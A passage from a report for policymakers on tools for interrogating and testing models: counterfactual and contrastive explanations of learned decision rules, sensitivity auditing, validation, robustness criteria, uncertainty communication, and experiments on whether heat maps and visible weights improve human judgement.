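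Gajcin and colleagues tested EARL on a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. A learned rule decides how many bikes to move between stations, using 38 pieces of information such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They picked 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered most and, for each, looked for a scenario in which the rule would have acted differently. All four methods found one 99% of the time.

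The quality of the scenarios varied by method. One method uses a neural network that takes more than half a day to train and then produces a scenario in under a millisecond. Only 82% of its scenarios were plausible. The rest broke constraints such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. Its scenarios also differed from the real situation in about 69% of the 38 inputs, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The other three methods search through situations that the simulation can reach, so all their scenarios were plausible. They took between 35 seconds and about three minutes each, but an official preparing for a meeting could easily wait that long for a better answer.

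"Plausible" here means possible in the simulation. A scenario in which a pandemic rule lifts restrictions after two quiet weeks is no more realistic than the simulated virus. Nobody has tested whether EARL's answers help people, a limitation it shares with much of this research. In a separate experiment with house prices, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm earlier findings that counterfactuals giving a single alternative improve people's understanding and trust.

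### Why not the other option?

Ministers usually weigh a recommendation against an alternative they have in mind, often one that their party has promised. A contrastive explanation compares the recommended option with the alternative a person names. The most useful version compares projected outcomes, which analysts get by running the simulation from the same starting point with each option.

A single score for each option is not enough for this. Suppose a pandemic model weights health and the economy equally, and gives strict restrictions a welfare score of 64 and moderate ones 63.

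| | Health | Economy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict restrictions | 70 | 58 | 64 |
| Moderate restrictions | 60 | 66 | 63 |

The options have almost the same totals, but the separate columns show a large gain in health and a large loss to the economy that nearly cancel out. A minister who gives jobs slightly more weight than the formula does has a good reason to choose the moderate option, but could not have seen that from the totals.

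PolicyExplainer, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) present in *Why?*, lets people put such questions to a learned decision rule (the technical meaning of "policy") by clicking on a chart. One panel shows the future score that the rule expects from each available action. When a user asks "why not?" about another action, the program finds the most similar situation in which the rule would have chosen it and displays the conditions of both situations together, rather than comparing outcomes.

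One of its examples is a simulated robot that collects boxes. The robot can hold two at a time but walks past the second box. The comparison of conditions shows that it picks up a box only when its hands are empty. That describes the behavior accurately but doesn't show what would go wrong if the robot took both boxes. The expected scores do show this, and they are only slightly lower for picking up the second box than for leaving it.

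Those scores assume that the robot takes the alternative action once and then goes back to following its rule. For a pandemic, this would mean comparing one week of moderate restrictions, followed by whatever the rule recommends, with strict restrictions from the start. A government that wanted moderate restrictions all winter would need a different comparison, which might make the alternative look better or worse. The tool also cannot compare options outside the model. If a rule only sets the strictness of restrictions, users cannot ask the tool why the government should not improve ventilation in schools.

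Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answer similar questions about teams of simulated robots, each following its own rule. Their program works from records of what the robots did. If one task was always complete before another began, the program reports that it must come first. If the records leave the order unclear, the program reports that the task *may* have to come first. Such a warning would be valuable in an explanation written for a minister, but most explanation tools don't give one.

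### What does it do in general?

An official who must approve a system without seeing every decision it makes needs to know how it usually behaves. One way to find out is to build a stand-in, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Analysts run the complex model on many cases, record its answers, and train a readable model to reproduce them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, lists 34 that build stand-ins for learned decision rules. Half of those use decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action.

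PolicyExplainer takes its answers from such a tree. For "why this action?", it lists the conditions on the path from the first question to the action. For "when does it take this action?", it finds the three paths that cover the most situations. Using only three paths keeps the answer short but leaves out rare situations, and a health ministry may care most about what a rule does in a rare emergency.

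The trees had a fidelity of at least 99%, so they almost always chose the same action as the rule. Mishra and colleagues achieved this partly by letting each tree memorise its examples, which they considered safe because they had every situation available. But their most realistic example, which recommends drugs for HIV patients, has infinitely many possible situations, and they used the 568 they judged most important. High fidelity on those 568 does not guarantee that the tree will match the rule for a new patient.

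High fidelity can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a stand-in matches a pandemic rule in 990 out of 1,000 simulated weeks, and the other ten are the first weeks of ten outbreaks. Its fidelity is 99%, but it fails to match the rule every time an outbreak begins. Reporting fidelity separately for situations where a mistake would do serious harm would be more informative.

A behaviour summary shows examples of what the rule does, without using a stand-in. A program called HIGHLIGHTS picks short video clips of moments when the choice of action matters most, but viewers can't choose the clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people request them. In its driving game, a user could ask for every clip in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 different requests.

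Amitai and colleagues tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a planted fault. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault and guessed the trigger. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT and five with HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the eight ended with exactly the right trigger, compared with one of the five. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for their guesses rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS.

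Thirteen people are too few to prove much, and the HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, but the way people worked is informative. Students with ASQ-IT could request clips that might prove them wrong, and six of the eight revised their guess. Three of the five with HIGHLIGHTS abandoned a correct guess for a vaguer one. One complained that another hundred clips of the same behaviour would not help without a way to refute the idea.

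ASQ-IT can show only behavior that has already been recorded, because it searches a library of clips. If a search returns nothing, the car may never behave that way, or it may just not have done so in the recorded clips. One student wanted to give the car a difficult task and see whether it failed, but the researcher explained that the system could only show clips that matched the request. Similarly, an official using such a tool to review a pandemic rule could not see how the rule would respond to an outbreak worse than any that had been simulated.

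### Who has tried these tools?

Few public decision-makers have used any of these tools in a published test. The closest example is a 2024 study by Nagy and Molontay, listed in the review *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025). They showed 10 decision-makers in higher education and 42 students SHAP, LIME and two other kinds of chart for a model that predicts which students will drop out. They measured how often people answered questions about the charts correctly and how useful and attractive people found the charts.

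| Tool | Subject of the test | People who tried it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME charts | Predictions of student dropout | 10 higher-education decision-makers and 42 students |
| PolicyExplainer | A taxi game, a box-collecting robot and HIV drugs | 10 computing students and 3 HIV researchers |
| ASQ-IT | A driving game | 40 members of the public and 13 graduate students |
| EARL | Simulated bike-sharing | Nobody |

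The Dutch police officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment were also real users, but they read explanations from a mock system rather than from any of these tools.

The tests also measured different things. All ten students who tried PolicyExplainer preferred it to a version with explanations written as long sentences, and all ten rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 for increasing their trust in the system. Mishra and colleagues did not check whether the students could predict what the rule would do next or spot a bad decision, so the ratings could be as high for a misleading explanation as for a good one. Amitai and colleagues planted a fault and counted how many people found it. This is a much better test, although finding a bug in a driving game is very different from judging a climate target.

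Amarasinghe and colleagues reviewed the field and found no well-designed trial showing that any explanation method helped policymakers trust a model to the right degree. They want trials that use a real policy problem, real data and the people who will act on the results, and that compare decisions made with and without explanations. The dropout study partly meets that standard, since it showed the charts to people who run universities.

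## How can a decision-maker test whether a recommendation survives errors in the model?

Interrogation tools show how a model reached its recommendation, but testing the recommendation requires other methods. Analysts can change the model's assumptions, compare its forecasts with actual outcomes, or run a different model, and check whether the same option still ranks first. Decision-makers can seldom run these tests themselves, so they need to know which ones to ask for.

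### Changing the assumptions

*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) pairs uncertainty analysis with sensitivity analysis. Uncertainty analysis measures how much a model's output varies overall when its uncertain inputs vary, and sensitivity analysis traces that variation to particular inputs.

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time. A town with an old sea wall, for example, might be considering a new flood barrier. The model puts the barrier's net benefit at £30 million, assuming that storms will be severe and the old wall is weak. The analysts doubt both assumptions, so they run the model for all four combinations.

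| Net benefit (£ million) | Old wall is weak | Old wall is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storms | 30 | 20 |
| Mild storms | 10 | −20 |

Changing only the storm assumption lowers the net benefit to £10 million, and changing only the wall assumption lowers it to £20 million, so the barrier seems worth building either way. But if both assumptions are wrong, the old wall can withstand the storms, the barrier prevents almost nothing, and the town loses £20 million. An analyst who changed one assumption at a time would miss that combination. Ten doubtful assumptions with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and changing one at a time covers 11 of them.

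In the essay *When All Models Are Wrong* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2014), Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz call sensitivity analysis perfunctory when it changes only one factor at a time. Lo Piano and colleagues report that the vast majority of sensitivity analyses in nutrition and public health economics still work this way, although the factors in those models probably interact.

A variance-based analysis changes all the assumptions together. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the four results in the table are equally likely, their mean is 10 and their variance is 350. The analyst then works out how much of that variance comes from the storms alone. The average benefit is 25 if storms are severe and −5 if they are mild, and the variance of those two averages is 225. Dividing 225 by 350 gives the first-order index for storms, which is 0.64. In general:

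S<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>]) ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the model's output, X<sub>i</sub> is one uncertain input, and E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>] is the average output when the analyst fixes that input at a particular value and lets everything else vary. For the wall, the two averages are 20 and 0, their variance is 100, and the index is 0.29. The remaining 0.07 comes from the interaction between the two assumptions.

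The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the town learned the true value of that input. Saltelli and Funtowicz mention a report that removing one uncertainty would cut the variance of a predicted health effect by 40%. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the prediction, would fall by only 23%, so a minister who took the 40% to mean that nearly half the doubt would go might overestimate the benefit.

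An input with a large sensitivity index may also be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the cost of every pension reform depends on the same wage forecast. The forecast could account for most of the variance in each cost, but if it moves all the costs equally, it cannot change which reform is cheapest. Analysts can avoid this problem by applying sensitivity analysis to the difference between the two leading options' scores instead of to each score.

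These tests depend on the ranges that analysts choose for the inputs. Choosing them well is often slow and expensive, and anyone who wants a result to look firm can choose narrow ones. The model's equations may also be wrong. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying the model's mathematical relationships and boundaries as well as its inputs. The test of the pandemic rules did not vary all three.

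### Checking the model against the past

Some errors lie outside every range the analysts thought to try, and only real-world data can expose them. *[In]Credible Models* (2024) describes a fisheries model that overestimated how fast cod would reproduce. Officials believed it, and the resulting overfishing nearly wiped out North Atlantic cod.

Analysts can test a model against past data by fitting it only to records up to a certain date and using it to forecast the later ones. They then compare its errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be the same as this year. If a complex model is no more accurate than the simple rule, there is little reason to trust it. Analysts can also check the model's stated uncertainty. About 19 out of 20 outcomes should fall inside its 95% intervals, so if 6 out of 20 fall outside, the intervals are probably too narrow.

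The choice of test period matters. The property-deed forecasts from Kolkman's fieldwork were too low in the years of growth and too high later. An analyst who tested them only on the growth years would have raised the later forecasts, making them even less accurate.

Testing a model's forecasts against new data can also increase officials' trust in it. *Visual preferences for communicating modelling* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its COVID-19 interviews. In March 2021, Canada's public health agency presented a forecast of the Alpha variant's effects, and a month later it showed the same chart with the new data laid over it. Canadian policymakers had at first found steep exponential curves hard to believe, but their confidence grew as the data came in. However, *[In]Credible Models* notes that reviewers of COVID-19 simulations found little validation or documentation.

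Past data matter less for some purposes. Yücel and van Daalen (2009), in *An Objective-Based Perspective on Assessment of Model-Supported Policy Processes*, argue that the right test depends on what the model is for. In Bhutan, researchers turned a model of a water dispute into a role-playing game to help villages negotiate. The game could do this without forecasting water supplies accurately, but a model used to recommend a barrier or a fishing quota needs accurate forecasts.

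Even a model that fits past data perfectly may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose schools closed in the same week that frightened people began to stay at home. One epidemic model explains the fall in infections by the closures, and another by the public's caution. Both models fit the records equally well, but they lead to opposite recommendations about reopening schools.

### Comparing independent models

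A minister who saw only one of those epidemic models would not have known that the evidence was ambiguous. Comparing models can reveal such ambiguity, which is one reason the European Commission's analysts used three energy models for the 2040 climate target. Lo Piano and colleagues note that different teams can get different results even from the same data, because each makes many small choices. They would like analysts to try as many combinations of these choices as they can and report how the conclusions vary.

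Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of ranking the wrong option first. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If their errors can come only from a population forecast they all share, the chance is still 20%, and the second and third models add no evidence. A decision-maker should therefore ask what data and assumptions the models share, as well as how many models there are.

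Flood modellers in Britain shared an error that comparing their models would not have caught. Saltelli and Funtowicz describe research on recurrent flooding by a team that included Stuart Lane of Durham University. For years, modellers had weighed the costs and benefits of flood defences without considering whether to store water upstream, partly because their software filled in hollows in the landscape so that all the water flowed downhill. Models with that feature could have agreed on the best flood wall and still all missed upstream storage. The option emerged only when local people joined the work and the team built a new model with them.

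### Looking for the conditions in which an option fails

Scenario discovery works back from an option's failures to the assumptions that cause them, whereas a sensitivity analysis starts with the assumptions and measures their effects. Analysts first define failure, for example as a barrier losing money. They then run the option through many combinations of assumptions and mark the ones in which it fails. A program searches for a short description of what those combinations have in common.

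Suppose the barrier loses money in 200 out of 1,000 runs. The program finds that 150 of these have both mild storms and an old wall that lasts beyond 2060. Another 30 runs have both conditions, but the barrier pays for itself. The two conditions together therefore cover 75% of the failures, and 83% of the runs that meet them are failures.

The town can therefore have engineers inspect the wall, or lay the foundations now and wait for better storm data before building the rest. The 200 failures would imply a 20% chance that the barrier loses money only if the analysts had sampled the combinations in proportion to how likely they are, which the analysts may not know.

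### Choosing when no option is best everywhere

An option is robust if it does acceptably well under many assumptions. "Acceptably well" can be defined in several ways, which can lead to different recommendations. The table below gives the benefits of three invented options in three scenarios. An option's regret in a scenario is how far its benefit falls below that of the best option there. In the third scenario, for example, the best option is C, with a benefit of 55. A has a benefit of 20, so its regret is 35.

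| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst result | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

A model that assumes the first scenario will recommend A. A minister who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should choose B, and one who wants the best worst-case outcome should choose C. The model's numbers are the same in each case, so the recommendation depends on the criterion.

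C yields 5 more than B in the third scenario, but its guarantee means accepting 25 less in the first and 15 less in the second. If the first two scenarios are equally likely, C has a higher average than B only when the third is more than 80% likely. Similarly, if the second and third scenarios are equally likely, A has a higher average than B only when the first is more than 60% likely. Many ministers could say whether 60% sounds too high, even though few could put an exact probability on the first scenario.

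A recommendation based on regret can also be manipulated by adding an option. Suppose a lobbyist proposes option D, which yields nothing in the first two scenarios and 100 in the third. D's worst regret is 100, so nobody using this criterion would choose it. But D raises the best result in the third scenario to 100, so B's worst regret rises to 50 while C's stays at 45. The recommendation switches from B to C, although neither option has changed.

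Comparing worst cases avoids that trick but is open to another. If somebody deletes the third scenario as too pessimistic, B has the best worst case instead of C. A minister should therefore ask who chose the options and scenarios, and what they left out.

### Auditing the question as well as the numbers

Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis to how modellers framed the problem and to the interests behind the model. Saltelli and Funtowicz compare it to a tax audit because it comes at the end, when the model is about to influence a decision, and is meant to keep people honest.

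The version that Lo Piano and colleagues use has seven rules. Auditors check whether the mathematics is there mainly to impress, and look for unstated assumptions and exaggerated or hidden uncertainty. They expect modellers to test sensitive assumptions before critics do, open the model to inspection, and vary the inputs thoroughly. They also ask whether the modellers did "the right sums", which includes asking who would lose from the policy and whether the analysis considered their concerns.

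Some models require surprisingly specific assumptions. Saltelli and Funtowicz quote the economist John Kay on the British transport department's method for assessing projects, which requires values for people's time in 13 different activities in 2053. The department publishes these values on its website. An ordinary sensitivity analysis might vary them by 10%, while an auditor would ask whether anybody could know them.

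Other assumptions are partly value judgements. One is the discount rate, which economists use to decide how much future harm should count today. £1 million of damage a century from now counts as about £370,000 today at a rate of 1% a year, and about £20,000 at 4%. According to Saltelli and Funtowicz, the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change did its sensitivity analysis only after the economist William Nordhaus had criticised its discount rate. By then, even a good analysis could look like a defence of the team's existing conclusion.

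Lo Piano and colleagues also audit PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds' skills, which ranked 79 countries in 2018. The organisers publish a margin of error for each country's score, but it leaves out the effect of excluding some pupils, such as recent immigrants. In earlier rounds, some countries excluded more pupils than the organisers' limit of 5%. Auditors would also question two premises that no margin of error covers: that one international standard can measure what pupils need, and that the main purpose of education is economic growth.

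An audit produces no score, and a determined opponent can find something to question in any model. Saltelli and Funtowicz concede that people could use audits as a pretext to obstruct regulation. They also say that estimating the cost of climate change 200 years ahead verges on the irresponsible, which goes too far if it means governments should do without such estimates. A government still has to set a climate target, and any target implies some view of the damage. It would do better to test whether its preferred target is still justified under a wide range of damage estimates.

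### Does admitting uncertainty cost credibility?

Ministers and modellers may hesitate to publish these test results for fear that nobody will believe the recommendation. Researchers have studied a simpler case by showing people a number with or without a statement of its uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others were told that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

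*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) used the same three formats for COVID-19 statistics. One of its experiments gave 2,309 people in the UK a figure for daily deaths in either the past week or the coming week.

| Average trust in the number (1 to 7) | Number alone | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
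| Van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK deaths | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

In both experiments, the verbal warning clearly reduced trust in the number, while the effect of the range was small enough to be chance. Larger samples show that a range does reduce trust slightly. Across van der Bles and colleagues' four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning by 0.55. When Kerr and colleagues tested 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale and a warning by 0.26.

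People's trust in whoever produced the number hardly changed when they saw a range. This was also true outside the laboratory, when van der Bles and colleagues added a range to the unemployment rate in a real BBC News article and 1,531 readers trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as before. People who disliked immigration trusted the official immigration figure less, but they reacted to the range much as everyone else did.

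This is good news for honest officials, but it may be partly because readers don't take much notice of ranges. In the British experiment, the forecast for the coming week was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. People who saw the range judged the number no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone. In other experiments a range did make numbers seem less certain, but van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling its width made little difference.

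Charts have the same problem. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, showed Americans forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and asked them to rate their trust from 0 to 100. In one experiment, 800 people saw the same forecast with the same shaded interval, but the confidence level on the label varied by group. Average trust was 70 with a 95% label and 51 with a 25% label. A 25% interval should miss the true figure three times out of four, so 51 seems far too high.

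In two other experiments, with 499 people in total, participants also predicted whether deaths would rise or fall over the next two weeks. They generally trusted a chart with a 95% interval more than charts with several research groups' forecasts, but the interval chart was among the worst at helping them predict the 32% fall that followed. Trust in charts with several forecasts tended to rise with the number of forecasts until there were between six and nine. But both experiments covered the same two weeks, and a chart could do badly because the forecast was wrong rather than because the display was poor.

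*Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average competing forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. A minister who relied on a single forecast in this way would lose most of the benefit of comparing models.

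The choice of scale can matter as much as the treatment of uncertainty. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) showed 2,549 people different charts of the same data. In the first experiment, charts of total deaths so far, which can never fall, raised people's sense of risk by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Charts of weekly deaths had no clear effect overall.

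Both playing down and stressing a model's uncertainty can reduce trust. Kreps and Kriner's *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for science-based policy at first, but later reversals could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science. Stressing the uncertainty could also erode trust in some contexts. A survey reported in *'Follow the science'* found that people who strongly agreed that scientists' predictions had been faulty trusted scientists almost 1.9 points less on an 11-point scale. This is a correlation, and distrust may have made people judge the predictions more harshly.

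Officials need forecasts they can act on as well as believe, and some in Hadley and colleagues' study found wide intervals useless. Advisers in New Zealand called charts with wide intervals "crayon diagrams", and modellers there switched to showing 10 to 15 possible paths of the epidemic. South Korean modellers instead showed a single best estimate, because the government could not tell from several estimates whether cases were going up or down.

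All these experiments tested single figures or forecasts, not recommendations published with the conditions in which they would fail. Hadley and colleagues' interviews suggest that officials might welcome such recommendations. Policymakers in many of the countries studied readily understood "if A, then B" scenarios and used them to plan hospital beds.

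## Does looking inside a model improve judgement or only confidence?

Visual inspection means judging a model by looking at a picture of how it works, such as a chart of its weights or a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that most affected the model's answer. Forecast charts are different because they show what a model predicts.

If inspecting a model improves people's judgement, they will follow more of its good advice or reject more of its bad advice. If it only makes them more confident, they will report more trust without making better decisions. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes with a trust questionnaire alone.

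### Visible weights and overpriced apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in people's estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

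The first experiment had 1,250 participants. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had evidently understood it. They also said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. But on ten ordinary apartments, the two groups followed the predictions about equally closely. On average, people would have done better by always accepting the predicted price.

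The researchers used an unusual apartment to test whether people would notice a model's mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. The model's weights showed the cause of the mistake, but people who could see them stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

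In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. This time, seeing the weights made no difference to how well people corrected the mistake. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted the earlier participants from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who were not warned, people who saw the weights again did worse. People who were warned corrected more of the error, and did about as well whether or not they saw the weights.

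These experiments measured reliance and error correction directly, and in all of them, seeing the weights failed to help people correct a mistake. The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50 for the task. A ministry economist with a week to study the model might well do better.

### Do experienced people read the charts any better?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use charts like those SHAP produces, and surveyed 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists trust these tools too much and misuse them.

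Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience a more practical task. Two models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from mislabelled photographs and detected cars instead. Participants had to say which model was more likely to be right about a given photograph.

People chose correctly 68% of the time without heat maps. With heat maps throughout, they scored 49% using one method and 67% using another. They scored 76% when they had artificial maps throughout, which the researchers designed to follow simple rules and nearly reveal the answer. None of these scores differed significantly from 68%, though the drop to 49% came close to statistical significance. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a real benefit or harm from the maps.

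In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer. If the model had found no bus or train in the original, blurring rarely made it find one. Among participants without heat maps, 83% mentioned this simple pattern, compared with about one in eight of those with real heat maps. Some of the others developed elaborate theories, such as that the model had trouble with vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees. Like the people who priced apartments, they missed something obvious when they had more to look at.

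The most striking rise in trust appears in *Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020), a study of software that builds and selects models automatically. Twenty students with machine-learning experience reviewed screenshots describing four models for approving loans. Each student saw the standard screens and a version with extra pictures. Half of the students got charts of the input data, and the other half got a diagram of how the software had constructed new inputs.

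Drozdal and colleagues found that students' average trust in the models was 3.2 out of 5 with the standard screens and 4.1 with extra pictures. Only 3 of the 20 students would have put any of the models into use after seeing the standard screens, but 16 would have done so after seeing the extra pictures, even though the models had not improved. Some of the rise may have been justified, because a student who won't use a model to approve loans before seeing its data is being careful. But the study measured only what students said about their trust, understanding and willingness to use a model, and did not test whether they could find a planted fault.

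The content of the pictures may not have mattered much. Nine of the ten students who saw the diagram would have used a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the data charts. Yet when the same 20 students ranked 27 kinds of information by importance for trust, knowing how the software constructed its inputs came 25th. Simply getting more explanation may have reassured the students, but groups of ten are too small to settle this.

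### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

People cannot learn much about a model from a picture that would look much the same for a completely different model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests for heat maps, which computer scientists call saliency maps.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the heat map each time. The random numbers destroy everything the network has learned, so a map that depended on that learning should change a lot. The second test shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a photograph of a shoe might have the label "shirt", and trains a new network on them. The new network can memorise the wrong labels but does no better than guessing on new images. If analysts shuffled the diagnoses for a set of medical scans, trained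 a new network on them and got the same heat maps, the maps could not have been explaining how the scans related to the diagnoses.

Some popular methods failed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and a method built on it hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird next to the answer "bird" may find the explanation convincing, even though the outline would have appeared whatever the network had learned.

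The maps from other methods changed numerically but still looked convincing. One of these methods multiplies the value of each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the model's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. In a weighted sum, a pixel's gradient is its weight. The table shows four pixels from an invented picture of a white digit on a black background. The maps show the size of each product without its sign.

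| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Random weight | Map from trained model | Map from random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit | 1 | 5 | −3 | 5 | 3 |
| Digit | 1 | −4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Background | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps pick out the digit, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero, but their signs differ. In the trained model, the first digit pixel counts towards the answer and the second counts against it, while in the random model the signs are reversed. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in a real network. The shape of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but a similarity score that took account of the signs fell to about zero almost immediately.

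Two other methods passed, including the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Researchers still use the test on new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to its own heat maps, which changed a lot. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model and still mislead the viewer. The tests don't involve people, so they cannot measure trust, reliance or error detection.

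### Do people notice when a heat map is wrong?

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of strangers in photographs. Most participants also saw a model's prediction, and some saw a heat map with it. The predictions always came from the same reasonably good model, but the maps varied in quality. Some came from that model and highlighted details such as the eyes and wrinkles. Others came from a flawed model that had learned to use the background, and the rest were random blobs around the edge of the picture.

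| What people saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and correct map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and flawed model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the prediction helped, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. A version with no map that introduced the model as a teammate called Pat did as well as the version with correct maps.

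Chu and colleagues measured trust by the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction, which is closer to a measure of reliance. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce it, even when the prediction was poor, though the data are compatible with random maps pushing guesses almost a year and a half further from the prediction. Some participants did notice that the maps highlighted the wrong places. One remarked that the model had done badly at recognising faces, but that "the ages sound mostly correct". This was a sensible response because the model was decent and only the map was faulty, but it would have been a mistake if the model had actually been using the wallpaper to guess people's ages.

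Heat maps have helped people a little when the task was to understand the model. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples, and half the participants saw heat maps on those examples. They predicted correctly 60.7% of the time with the maps and 55.1% without, a difference of less than one photograph per person. Guessing would have given about 50%. The maps drew people's attention to particular features that affected the network, but this helped them only a little to predict its response to a new photograph.

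### Heat maps for learned decision rules

Researchers have also used heat maps to explain learned decision rules. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed this practice in programs that play Atari video games. They found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 papers. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the program's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had any further evidence.

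One well-known explanation concerns Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A trained program often tunnels through the bricks and sends the ball behind the wall to destroy many at once. The heat map is bright around the tunnel, so the program seems to have learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the tunnel to another part of the wall. If the explanation were right, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel wherever it was placed, but the pattern of brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position. The claim that the program had learned to aim at tunnels was more general than its behaviour justified.

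They also studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. There was almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, although viewers might expect nearby enemies to be the brightest because the program has to avoid them. Moving enemies closer also made no clear difference. The displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character.

The researchers then altered the score in several ways while the program played. The program did worse, by an amount that varied with the alteration, but the heat maps stayed much the same. From the brightness, a viewer could correctly guess that the score mattered, but not how the program used it or which changes to it would make the program play badly.

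Atrey and colleagues concluded that heat maps are useful for finding ideas to test but cannot establish an explanation by themselves. Their study had no participants and examined claims made by researchers, who presumably read heat maps more carefully than most officials would. This kind of testing would also work for a pandemic rule. If a chart suggests that the rule responds to hospital admissions, an analyst can change the admissions figure and see whether the recommended restrictions change.

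### Studies from 2024 to 2026

More recent studies have compared formats and used tasks closer to public decisions. They have not overturned the earlier results.

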